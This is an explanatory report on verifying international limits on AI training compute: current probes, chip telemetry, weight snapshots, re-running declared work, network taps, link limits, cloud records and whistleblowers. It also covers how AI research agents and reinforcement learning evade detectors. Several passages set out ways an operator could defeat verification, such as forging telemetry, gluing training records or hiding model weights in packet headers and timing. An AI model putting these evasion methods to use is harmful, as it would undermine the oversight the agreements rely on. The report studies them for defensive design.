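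When the recordings used to define normal work contained no idle time but those used to set the alarm threshold did, idle windows scored high and raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the failure was hard to notice, which makes it dangerous. A small amount of training in the recordings can make the monitor miss hidden episodes in the same way. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and know that the chip is doing only what the operator declared.

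It can also test the monitor by deliberately running known training. The working monitor flagged 100% of such windows, and the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. Ordinary training is easy to detect, though, and in some of Kimpson's experiments a monitor caught it but missed disguised training. He recommends test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden work would. The reference recordings should also span several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference recorded in about four minutes flagged 29% of the same workload on other days.

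### Many chips, other hardware and mixed jobs

Chip-level tests have used far smaller systems than a verifier would face. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in a single server. The two current-probe studies used one H200 each, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete update. A large run can take up to ten seconds per update, so a verifier would need longer recordings to be sure of capturing a complete one.

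Fitting a probe to every chip in a 200,000-chip cluster would be a huge undertaking, so a verifier would probably fit probes to a sample. If a hidden run occupies a tenth of the chips, 50 randomly placed probes would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of covering at least one chip in the run. This assumes the operator cannot steer the run away from the probes, so the verifier would have to move them without notice or conceal their positions. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, 50 probes would produce about 136 false alarms a day.

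All three studies used only Nvidia hardware. Rahman and Tajdari note that AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips remain untested. These chips report different telemetry, and their memory and arithmetic units may give the parameter update a different shape. The good transfer between Nvidia models is encouraging, but those models all come from one manufacturer.

A classifier can make errors when the permitted work changes, even on the same kind of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not text generation. Kimpson rebuilt their two classifiers from their data and applied them to his own recordings. The one that had learned from disguised training flagged all of his prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of his disguised runs. A verifier could not have known beforehand which error to expect.

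Real data centres also mix jobs far more than these experiments did. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users and the processing of large datasets among the gaps in their corpus. Kimpson's operator declared inference on only one model. A commercial service may run dozens under changing load, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the recordings would have to grow to cover this. Some work may not fit the label of training or inference, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on chips that are also serving users.

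### Why chip-reported readings need protection

Telemetry passes through software before it reaches the verifier. This is often acceptable for a cloud provider, because the provider controls the host computer. A customer who wants to hide training controls only the programs it runs, so it can change what the chip does but can't falsify the readings the provider receives. Ansari therefore rates workload classification as deployable now where the machines' operators cooperate.

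An operator that owns its chips also controls the host. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. The operator could then report ordinary inference while the chip does something else, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Ansari attributes this weakness to Nvidia having designed the counters for debugging.

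Rahman and Tajdari set out three protections that their results depend on:

- The monitoring program must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into its hardware, and the signature must show that they are fresh, so that the operator cannot send old recordings of permitted work.
- The chip or host must verify the monitoring program when it starts, so that the operator cannot substitute one that labels everything as inference.

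Nvidia's chips already have part of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch so that a remote party can check it. This shows which software started, but not what the chip does in the following weeks. The feature's main purpose is to keep a customer's data secret from the host. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have already broken it at low cost and that its stated protections do not cover advanced physical attacks, which a state could carry out. Protected routes for reading telemetry do not yet exist, according to Kimpson and colleagues, and on-chip counters that an inspector could trust would take years to develop before any agreement could rely on them.

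Monfared and colleagues explore a way to get some evidence of whether a chip is busy without trusting the chip or its host. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication or a search for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition, and times the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with other work. The puzzle contains new random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and the verifier can check the answer with little computation. A delay can suggest that the chip is busy but not what it is running, and the puzzles use power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators and do not claim that the method withstands a determined adversary.

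An external probe avoids the problem of forged counters because the operator's software never handles its readings. It could also help check telemetry. If a chip's telemetry shows steady inference while the current in its cable shows repeated update dips, the verifier has grounds to investigate even if its classifier detected nothing unusual in the telemetry. But someone has to stop the operator from moving the probe, shielding it or rerouting the cable. Kimpson's probe also did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the computer.

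## Checking an operator's declared workloads

An agreement that admits a verifier to a data centre can require the operator to make room for a probe, declare what its chips do, and keep evidence that the verifier can test later. The main proposals use similar procedures. The operator declares its chips and jobs, and a device or program records evidence while the chips work. The verifier then selects part of that evidence at random, reruns some of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result, and inspects the hardware for tampering.

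### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described this procedure in detail. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme aims to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for training that breaks agreed rules. It leaves consumer devices alone and keeps models, data and training settings confidential. It works as follows:

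1. Governments keep a directory of AI chips and their owners, and follow new chips through the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large untracked stock.
2. The firmware on each chip, meaning its built-in control software, occasionally records a snapshot of the model's parameters, or weights, from the chip's memory. A hash is enough. This is a short string computed from the weights that would come out differently if they changed.
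3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their snapshots. For each one, the operator has to produce a transcript in which the same weights appear.
5. A computing cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the transcript to check that the training really leads to those weights. It also checks whether the run obeyed the rules. The verifier learns the verdict but not the contents.

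Snapshots give direct evidence about use because only training changes the weights. If an operator moved a chip from serving to training between two inspections, the chip would hold hashes that match no declared model. Light fine-tuning would be easier to miss because it can leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small addition. A snapshot would reveal this only if it included the addition.

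The operator could also scramble the weights in memory so that the firmware does not recognise them. Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem for any record a chip makes of its own work. Shavit presents the design as a series of narrow technical challenges, including finding a reliable way to prove that a given transcript produced a given model.

### How many chips to check

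The verifier does not need to inspect every chip. If a check of any one chip would expose a hidden run with probability f, the chance that n random checks expose it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When the hidden run has left a trace on 5% of the chips, f is 0.05. Each check misses with probability 0.95, and 59 checks all miss with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5%. So 59 checks find the run with 95% probability, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The formula simplifies Shavit's, in which f is the number of snapshots a chip records per day.

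An operator can lower f by using fewer chips, but the run then takes longer. The table shows this trade-off for a run the size of Grok 4's at the gigawatt site from the earlier examples, with 917,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Checks needed for 95% detection | Duration of the run (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 73 |
| 10% | 29 | 182 |
| 5% | 59 | 365 |
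| 1% | 299 | 1,823 |

An operator that wanted to defeat 299 checks would need about five years. The checks give weaker protection against smaller jobs. The fine-tuning run that took two days on the whole site would take about six months on 1% of it, and an operator might accept that delay.

The chips also have to record a snapshot while the run is under way. Suppose they do so at random moments, on average once every ten days, and the operator uses the whole site for the two-day job. About 18% of the chips would hold a trace, and the verifier would need 15 checks for 95% detection. If the operator knew the snapshot times in advance, it could fit the job between snapshots and leave no trace.

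The formula also assumes that checking an affected chip always exposes the run. If the operator's false transcript passes half of those checks, f falls from 5% to 2.5% and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119. The formula doesn't account for honest mistakes either. If one innocent chip in a thousand has a lost or damaged record, 299 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling does little to shorten the delay, because with monthly inspections the inspector may learn of an 18-day run only after it has ended. An operator that expects discovery may not start a run, but one that needs the model for only a few weeks may not be deterred. Chips could send their hashes to the verifier every day, and the main delay would then be the time needed to check them. However, the verifier would depend on a communication link out of the operator's most sensitive site.

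### Running the declared work again

A declaration is of little use unless the verifier can test whether the operator did the work. For training, the verifier usually takes two neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the run) and repeats the training between them. For inference, the verifier checks that the declared model gives the declared answers to a random sample of prompts.

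The number of checkpoints largely determines how much compute the verifier needs. Suppose the operator divides a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 59 of them. This would take 1,000 H100s 99 days at 35% utilisation. Repeating 59 of 100,000 segments would take 10 days, but the operator would have to save a checkpoint about every 72 seconds in an 84-day run. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, those checkpoints would take up about 100 petabytes.

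Re-running segments also fails to catch some kinds of fraud. Baker and colleagues describe "gluing", in which an operator joins the records of separate runs and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join, so re-running 59 segments chosen at random from 100,000 would have about a 0.06% chance of finding a single join. The verifier therefore needs a test that takes less compute and can be run on every segment, such as checking for an abrupt jump in the weights.

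An operator could also choose the training data, or write the training code, so that a false record reproduces correctly. For example, the code might copy prepared weights out of the data instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties set the starting weights and the order of the data by a verifiably random method, so that the operator cannot choose them. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, as models normally do. Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but heuristic, with few experiments behind them. A fixed data order cannot work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

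Even an honest operator's results may not reproduce exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and the differences are larger between chip models. Baker and colleagues expect that operators can remove this randomness from inference with little overhead. In some training experiments, the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

#### A facility both sides trust

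Operators will not hand their models to a rival's inspectors, so the repeat runs need a building that protects both parties. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the computers. The operator's side controls the space around them, including cables, radio signals and people leaving. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a small amount can come out, ideally just a verdict of compliant or not.

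The verifier still needs computers that behave like the operator's. It could buy the same chips, though it may not trust the supplier. It could also ask the operator to convert its code to run on other hardware, or it could imitate the chip in software. Someone whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitation takes around 10,000 times the normal computation, which limits it to tiny samples. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the things governments would have to start building early.

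#### What the declarations leave over

Verifiers can test declared jobs by rerunning them. To find undeclared jobs, they use compute accounting, which measures how much chip time the verified jobs leave unexplained. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 66 million, the remaining 6 million are about 2.4% of the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. At that rate, the unexplained time over a year would be about 30% of the Grok 4 total.

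The same 8% gap across a million chips would leave enough chip time for about three runs of Grok 4's size each year, so a tolerance that is harmless today becomes dangerous as the stock grows. Baker and colleagues similarly consider methods that measure chips from outside best suited to the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms and larger stocks make small errors important.

Operators can also make the remainder look smaller. One could claim to have answered the same question a thousand times when it had only stored and reused the first answer. The verifier can look for duplicates and demand intermediate results that only a full calculation would produce. Useless instructions in the declared code are harder to deal with because the verifier has to show that they serve no purpose. Power meters and sensors on the chips can independently estimate how busy the hardware was, and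 Kimpson's test shows that a current probe can also check declared work directly.

### Recording what crosses the network

Every useful result must travel over a cable, so the verifier can collect evidence there without relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device hashes all data going in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator must keep the original data. The verifier can later challenge any hash, and the operator must then send the matching data to a trusted facility, which checks whether a declared job produced it.

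Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so that both parties receive the same signal. The operator can therefore confirm that the verifier gets the correct hashes and nothing more.

The device must also block ways of sending out data that the hashes do not cover. Network messages carry headers, and some header fields can hold almost any value. An operator sending a million messages a second could hide one byte of a secret model in each header and send out a trillion one-byte parameters in under 12 days. The device therefore overwrites these fields with random values, because attackers who could predict the values could hijack the connections. The two parties generate the values together, using a protocol in which neither controls the outcome. The device also changes the timing of messages, because an operator could encode data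 in the timing too.

Storage should not be an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging. At a million tokens a second, a service would produce about 17 terabytes of packaging a day, or 6.3 petabytes a year, a small amount for a large data centre.

The paper applies the same sampling formula to these records. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding a false one. But the hidden model in the example above takes up only one terabyte. If the operator disguised it as ordinary answers and spread it over a year's 6.3 petabytes of traffic, it would make up about 0.016% of the total. The 3,200 challenges would then have only about a 40% chance of exposing it, and the verifier would need about 19,000 to reach 95%.

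Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap at the boundary prevents the operator from taking out the results of hidden training, but not from doing the training. The tap also does not detect the training directly. These limits would matter less if the operator were a company that wants to sell a new model than if it were a state that wants to use one inside the same building. Cankaya and colleagues plan separate work on taps inside the cluster, which would record the data that chips exchange with one another.

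Taps on internal traffic would show use much more clearly, because training involves exchanging gradients between chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would log a random sample of this traffic so that the verifier could compare it with the declared job. To cover all of the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Taps farther from the chips would record only part of the traffic, and they would be useless on encrypted links unless the operator shared the keys.

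Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. The paper gives a design and assesses its feasibility, but nobody has yet reported a working device.

### Limiting the links between chips

A verifier can also make large-scale training impractical by restricting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link is fast enough to carry the text of questions and answers, but not the gradients that chips exchange during training.

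A group of chips sends out far less data when serving a model than when training one with other groups. Suppose a group of 128 chips generates 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 40 kilobytes a second. A link limited to one megabyte a second would have 25 times the capacity the service needs. For a model with a trillion parameters, the gradients from a single training step would fill about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and take more than 11 days to cross the same link.

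The group could still train by itself, but slowly. At 35% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 36 years for the improvement run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the gigawatt site finished in two days. A fine-tuning job of 10²³ FLOP would take only 26 days, so the limit hinders large runs but not small changes to a model.

Better training methods could weaken the bandwidth limit. If developers could compress the gradients a thousandfold and exchange them only once every 100 steps, each exchange would take 17 minutes. With ten-second steps, the chips would spend about as much time computing as waiting, so the run would take roughly twice as long instead of thousands of times as long. It is uncertain whether a frontier run could tolerate such compression, but Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. Text could also still leave freely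 under the limit, including text that a model has written to train another model elsewhere.

They still regard this as one of the more promising methods, probably achievable with minor changes to existing technology. It needs physical access and continued monitoring of the cables, but no access to code. The operator has to give up large training runs on those chips even when the agreement would allow them, so a limit suits sites that an agreement reserves for inference.

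### Chips that report on themselves or refuse work

Chips could produce the evidence themselves. In the strongest version that Baker and colleagues describe, each chip signs a certificate for every result, stating the code and data that produced it. A model would then come with a signed record of how it was made. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved control software, would stop the operator from switching the certificates off.

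This method gives the fullest view of what the chips compute, but the verifier has to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or in the next generation, would resist a determined state. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel counted in 2024 across its own and AMD's equivalent features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

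A separate device beside the chip avoids some of this. The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) approach puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. It can also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

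Both kinds of hardware could also enforce rules. A chip might slow down unless it received a regular licence from the verifier, so an undeclared cluster would soon become useless. This would remove the detection delay, but it would also let the verifier shut down a rival's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Alternatively, a few of the operator's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitored their communications. The verifier would then know about each licence but could not refuse one.

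### Cloud providers' records

A cloud provider's records show which customers have which chips and since when. They also show whether a customer asked for thousands of chips in one building with fast links between them. Such a request fits a large training run better than many small orders do, although a large inference service may need the same setup.

The records are most useful for ruling out large training runs. A customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days had 43 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. It could not have trained a similar model on those chips without much better algorithms. But six such contracts with six providers would be enough if the customer could make the sites work together. To detect that, someone has to combine the providers' records.

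Bills do not change when a customer switches its rented chips from inference to training, and some customers use confidential computing, which prevents the provider from reading the data on its own machines.

Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods. Companies can forge documents, although this is riskier when employees can safely report it. Providers may also be complicit. One remedy is to require providers to report violations on their own hardware, so that failure to report an obvious violation becomes evidence against the provider.

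### People who know what the chips are doing

Staff can reveal a change of use that instruments don't record, including one that is only planned. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that would let employees see some of what their employer has declared, meet the verifier regularly in person and report false statements confidentially. Verifiers could also interview staff, and some agreements might place evaluators inside the laboratories.

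The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how the chance that someone reports a violation depends on the number of people involved. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, of whom 85 had core roles. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with all 287, 57% with the core group, and under 10% with ten people. A state can choose loyal people and watch them closely, so their decisions would not be independent and the true chances are probably lower. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may replace some of the engineers who would know about a violation and could report it.

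### How the proposals fit together

The table compares each method's delay and the access it requires. The delays are inferred from how the methods work, not measured in trials.

| Method | Delay before the verifier learns of a change | What the operator has to open up |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Until the next inspection | Chip firmware, and full records of every training run |
| Re-running declared work | Days to months of computing after the sample | Code, data and checkpoints, inside a guarded facility |
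| Tap at the site's boundary | Until the verifier challenges a record | Hashes of all traffic, and the data behind those it challenges |
| Taps between chips | Potentially hours, if analysis is continuous | Internal traffic and any encryption keys |
| Limits on links | None for large runs, which the limit prevents | The layout of the network and physical access to it |
| Chips that issue certificates | Potentially minutes | A record of all code and data on the chips |
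| Cloud records | Up to a billing period, and no signal if the rented chips stay the same | Customer identities and contracts |
| Staff reports and interviews | Unpredictable | Private contact with employees |

Baker and colleagues organise such methods into six layers. One relies on the chips' own security features, one on network taps and one on sensors outside the chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to do the whole job, which has four parts:

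- The declared jobs must be real.
- They must comply with the rules.
- The known sites must have no undeclared jobs.
- There must be no hidden sites.

An operator that wants to cheat will choose the part of the system with the weakest check. If the verifier finds undeclared jobs at known sites 95% of the time but hidden sites only 30% of the time, it will catch such an operator only about 30% of the time. Small violations can also add up across the parts, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each part's threshold at half the overall limit.

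The main advantage of using six layers is redundancy. Three independent layers that each missed 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7%. The six layers are not fully independent, though. Network taps and external sensors probably both need a trusted facility to analyse their data, so a flaw in that facility would weaken both. Interviews and whistleblowing depend largely on the same people.

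Scher and Thiergart start instead from a policy goal, such as ensuring that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and ask which methods could verify that it is being met. They put more weight on access, arguing that inspectors in the building can often take the place of technology that isn't ready. They therefore think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided governments want it enough. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are ready to implement but their effectiveness is unclear. The two reports agree that most of the technical methods need years of research before they can be used.

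### What is in force in late 2026

None of these methods appears to be in use under an international agreement. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues described such agreements as a future possibility, and in November Kimpson wrote about what they "will need". Several governments have passed binding rules on how companies may use generative AI, what they must disclose and which tests they must run. Those rules apply to companies already under the government's authority and give rival states no right to inspect anything.

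The closest thing to a working example is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues describe it as a test of confidentiality between cooperating parties. It did not involve an operator trying to hide a training run.

Research funding has been small and mostly philanthropic. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024. Longview Philanthropy expected to grant another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods in 2025, only part of it for verification. Most of the specific problems Baker and colleagues identified were receiving little or no work at that time.

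Lack of verification is also one reason governments hesitate to agree to limits. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

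## Research agents, reinforcement learning and better algorithms

Most of the detectors that researchers have tested look for chips computing gradients in sync, or for the parameter update that follows. A developer can make its models much more capable while producing little of that signal. It can train them by reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating text. It can use AI agents in its research, and these run as ordinary inference. Or it can find a better algorithm, which may leave the load on the chips unchanged.

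### Training that mostly generates text

In each round of reinforcement learning, the chips run the current model on a set of tasks and generate many attempts at each. A program scores the attempts, for example by testing whether a piece of code works. The chips then compute gradients from the scored attempts, update the parameters and send the updated model to the chips that generate the next round of attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the gradient step resembles the training runs that detectors look for.

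This kind of training quickly became standard. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in 2025 that developers of all major general-purpose models were using it to improve reasoning, and that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its capability index, which combines many test scores, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The gap probably overstates the effect, because developers put their best work into reasoning models.

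In reinforcement learning, an operator can generate samples on some chips and update the model on others. If a hidden run occupies a tenth of a cluster and a fifth of its chips do the updates, only 2% of the cluster's chips compute gradients. Fifty randomly placed probes would then have a 64% chance of covering at least one of those chips, compared with 99.5% for a run that trains on all of its chips. The verifier would need 149 probes for a 95% chance. The one-fifth share is an assumption, because developers rarely publish the split.

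The pulse at the site's meter shrinks as well. Synchronised training could swing the 300-megawatt site's load by 112 megawatts. If only a fifth of the chips work in step, the swing falls to about 22 megawatts, less than the 27 that inference alone can cause. A detector that searches for a steady rhythm might still find the pulse amid the noise, but its designers tested it on ordinary synchronised runs.

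Memory and network traffic are better evidence here. A chip that serves customers may hold the same parameters for weeks, while one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning receives new parameters after each update. Shavit's snapshots could therefore reveal the chips that generate attempts as well as those that compute gradients, and a link with limited bandwidth would slow the transfer of each new copy of the parameters as much as it slows the transfer of gradients. Light fine-tuning would again be harder to detect.

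Other signs suggest that training and inference are becoming harder to separate. Systems such as *DeltaServe* fine-tune a model on the chips that are serving it. Epoch AI says "training compute" is hard to define, for example because a large model may generate training data for a smaller one. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 covered inference with tools as well as training. All of this is evidence about how developers work. Power or current recordings from a large reinforcement learning run would be more direct evidence, but none appear to be public.

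OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, however, reports that the company's base models, which have been pre-trained but have not undergone reinforcement learning, improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Pre-training a frontier model normally takes a large synchronised run, so detectors still have such runs to look for.

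### Research agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task with some independence. It reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The chips running it process prompts and generate text, much as they do when a customer chats with a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic also said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

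"Leads" means level 4 on the scale Epoch AI developed, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These numbers are self-reported, and no outsider can reproduce them. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company has acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

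Agents on this scale might barely affect a large site's load. If each of the 30,000 agents generated 50 tokens a second continuously, together they would produce 1.5 million tokens a second. At 10,000 tokens a second for each group of 128 chips, the rate in the earlier example of limited links, this would occupy about 19,200 chips, or 2% of the gigawatt site. Both speeds are assumptions, and agents also use computation to reread long files. Even if they used five times as many chips, an operator could hide them among its customers' requests. The experiments agents launch are more visible because many are training jobs, but a busy laboratory runs small training jobs all the time.

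The best outside estimate of what such help achieves is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data for the report. Scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

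Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain. If the contributions add, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff also told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants. Still, an analyst who tracked only the growth of training runs could not have explained a doubling in pace.

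An agreement that bans large training runs but allows inference on existing models would permit all of these agents. If the verifier re-ran a sample of the work, it would confirm that the work was inference. It would have to examine the content of the text to tell research from customer service, and operators want to keep that content confidential.

### Why algorithmic gains are hard to observe

Algorithmic efficiency may improve threefold a year or much more without any change in load, so an observer who measured load perfectly could still badly misjudge what a run will produce. The missing information has to come from people, documents or the models themselves.

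Information detailed enough to prove that a new method works is often detailed enough to let others copy it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that revealing what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An agreement between rivals would face the same objection whenever a verifier asked for proof about algorithms.

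The table lists the sources that could reveal these kinds of progress. The delays are rough judgements, and those for spies, intercepts and whistleblowers are the least certain because few cases become public.

| Source | What it can show | Typical delay | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources in the laboratory | New methods, planned runs, unreleased models | Days to months, once a source is in place | Intelligence services |
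| Interception and intrusion | Code, test results, internal messages | Days to weeks, while access lasts | Intelligence services |
| Whistleblowers | Work that an employee thinks is wrong or forbidden | Unpredictable | Verifiers, the home government, the press |
| Publications | A method in detail | Months after the work, or never | Anyone |
| Staff movements | The subjects a laboratory is building up | Weeks to months | Anyone, but mainly rival companies |
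| Released models | The capability reached, and the design if the weights are public | Weeks to many months after training | Anyone |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records and unreleased models | Days or weeks for the evaluator, months for the public | The evaluator, then readers of its reports |
| Measures that laboratories publish | The pace of research or of base models | Weeks to months, as the company chooses | Anyone |

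### Spies, intercepts and staff

A spy or an intruder could see an algorithmic gain in code and test results before any large run begins, which no sensor outside the building can do. However, rival states do not have equal access. According to AI Frontiers, security at Western laboratories is "shockingly lax", while Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate because the leading firms have close ties to the government and China places few limits on domestic surveillance. Those firms partly offset this by increasingly releasing open models, which foreigners can study.

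An intelligence service that obtains a new method has to test whether it works, and by then it has a copy. AI Frontiers warns that spying to monitor a rival is barely distinguishable from stealing its secrets, so the rival may treat both as theft. The rival could plant false information to appear further behind than it is. The service would also have to spread its effort widely, because at least a dozen US laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites.

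Whistleblowers are more useful for detecting a diversion of chips than for detecting an algorithmic gain. Finding a better algorithm breaks no rule unless an agreement restricts research, so an employee may have nothing to report. Only a handful of people may know about it, too. A secret reinforcement learning run on a large part of a cluster requires engineers to move other jobs, and some of them would probably ask why.

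Hiring and departures are easier to follow, and a cluster of hires in one subject can show where a laboratory expects progress, but these moves are little evidence of whether the work succeeded. A researcher who moves also knows their old laboratory's methods, which benefits the new employer more than any government. Publications give the clearest account of a method, but a laboratory can stop publishing. A halt in publication has occasionally been informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Many AI companies already keep their main methods private, so a similar halt would be much harder to notice.

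### Released models

Anyone can test a released model without relying on the developer's honesty, but the test may come months after training ends. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. The first had existed for at least three months when METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump.

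A release does not show how the developer achieved the improvement either. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tries to work out which OpenAI models are modified versions of one another, because OpenAI keeps the relationships secret. Two products with similar names may share a base model or come from separate pre-training runs. Open models are more informative because analysts can use the weights to count the parameters, study the design and measure how well the model predicts text.

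### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a laboratory, with access to some of its systems. Anthropic plans to admit several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

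ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which would be hard to classify with an outside sensor, but it will study the model's behaviour and how well OpenAI monitors the model. None of the four assignments is to report how OpenAI divides its chips or how fast its algorithms improve.

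Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can request more interviews and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Access to internal messages and employees matters for detecting a dash because engineers might discuss a sudden reassignment of chips long before it appeared in a formal record.

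*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that under Apollo's terms six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. An assessor might learn of a change in days, but if an 84-day run began when the assessors arrived, it would finish before a report published at the end of the four months.

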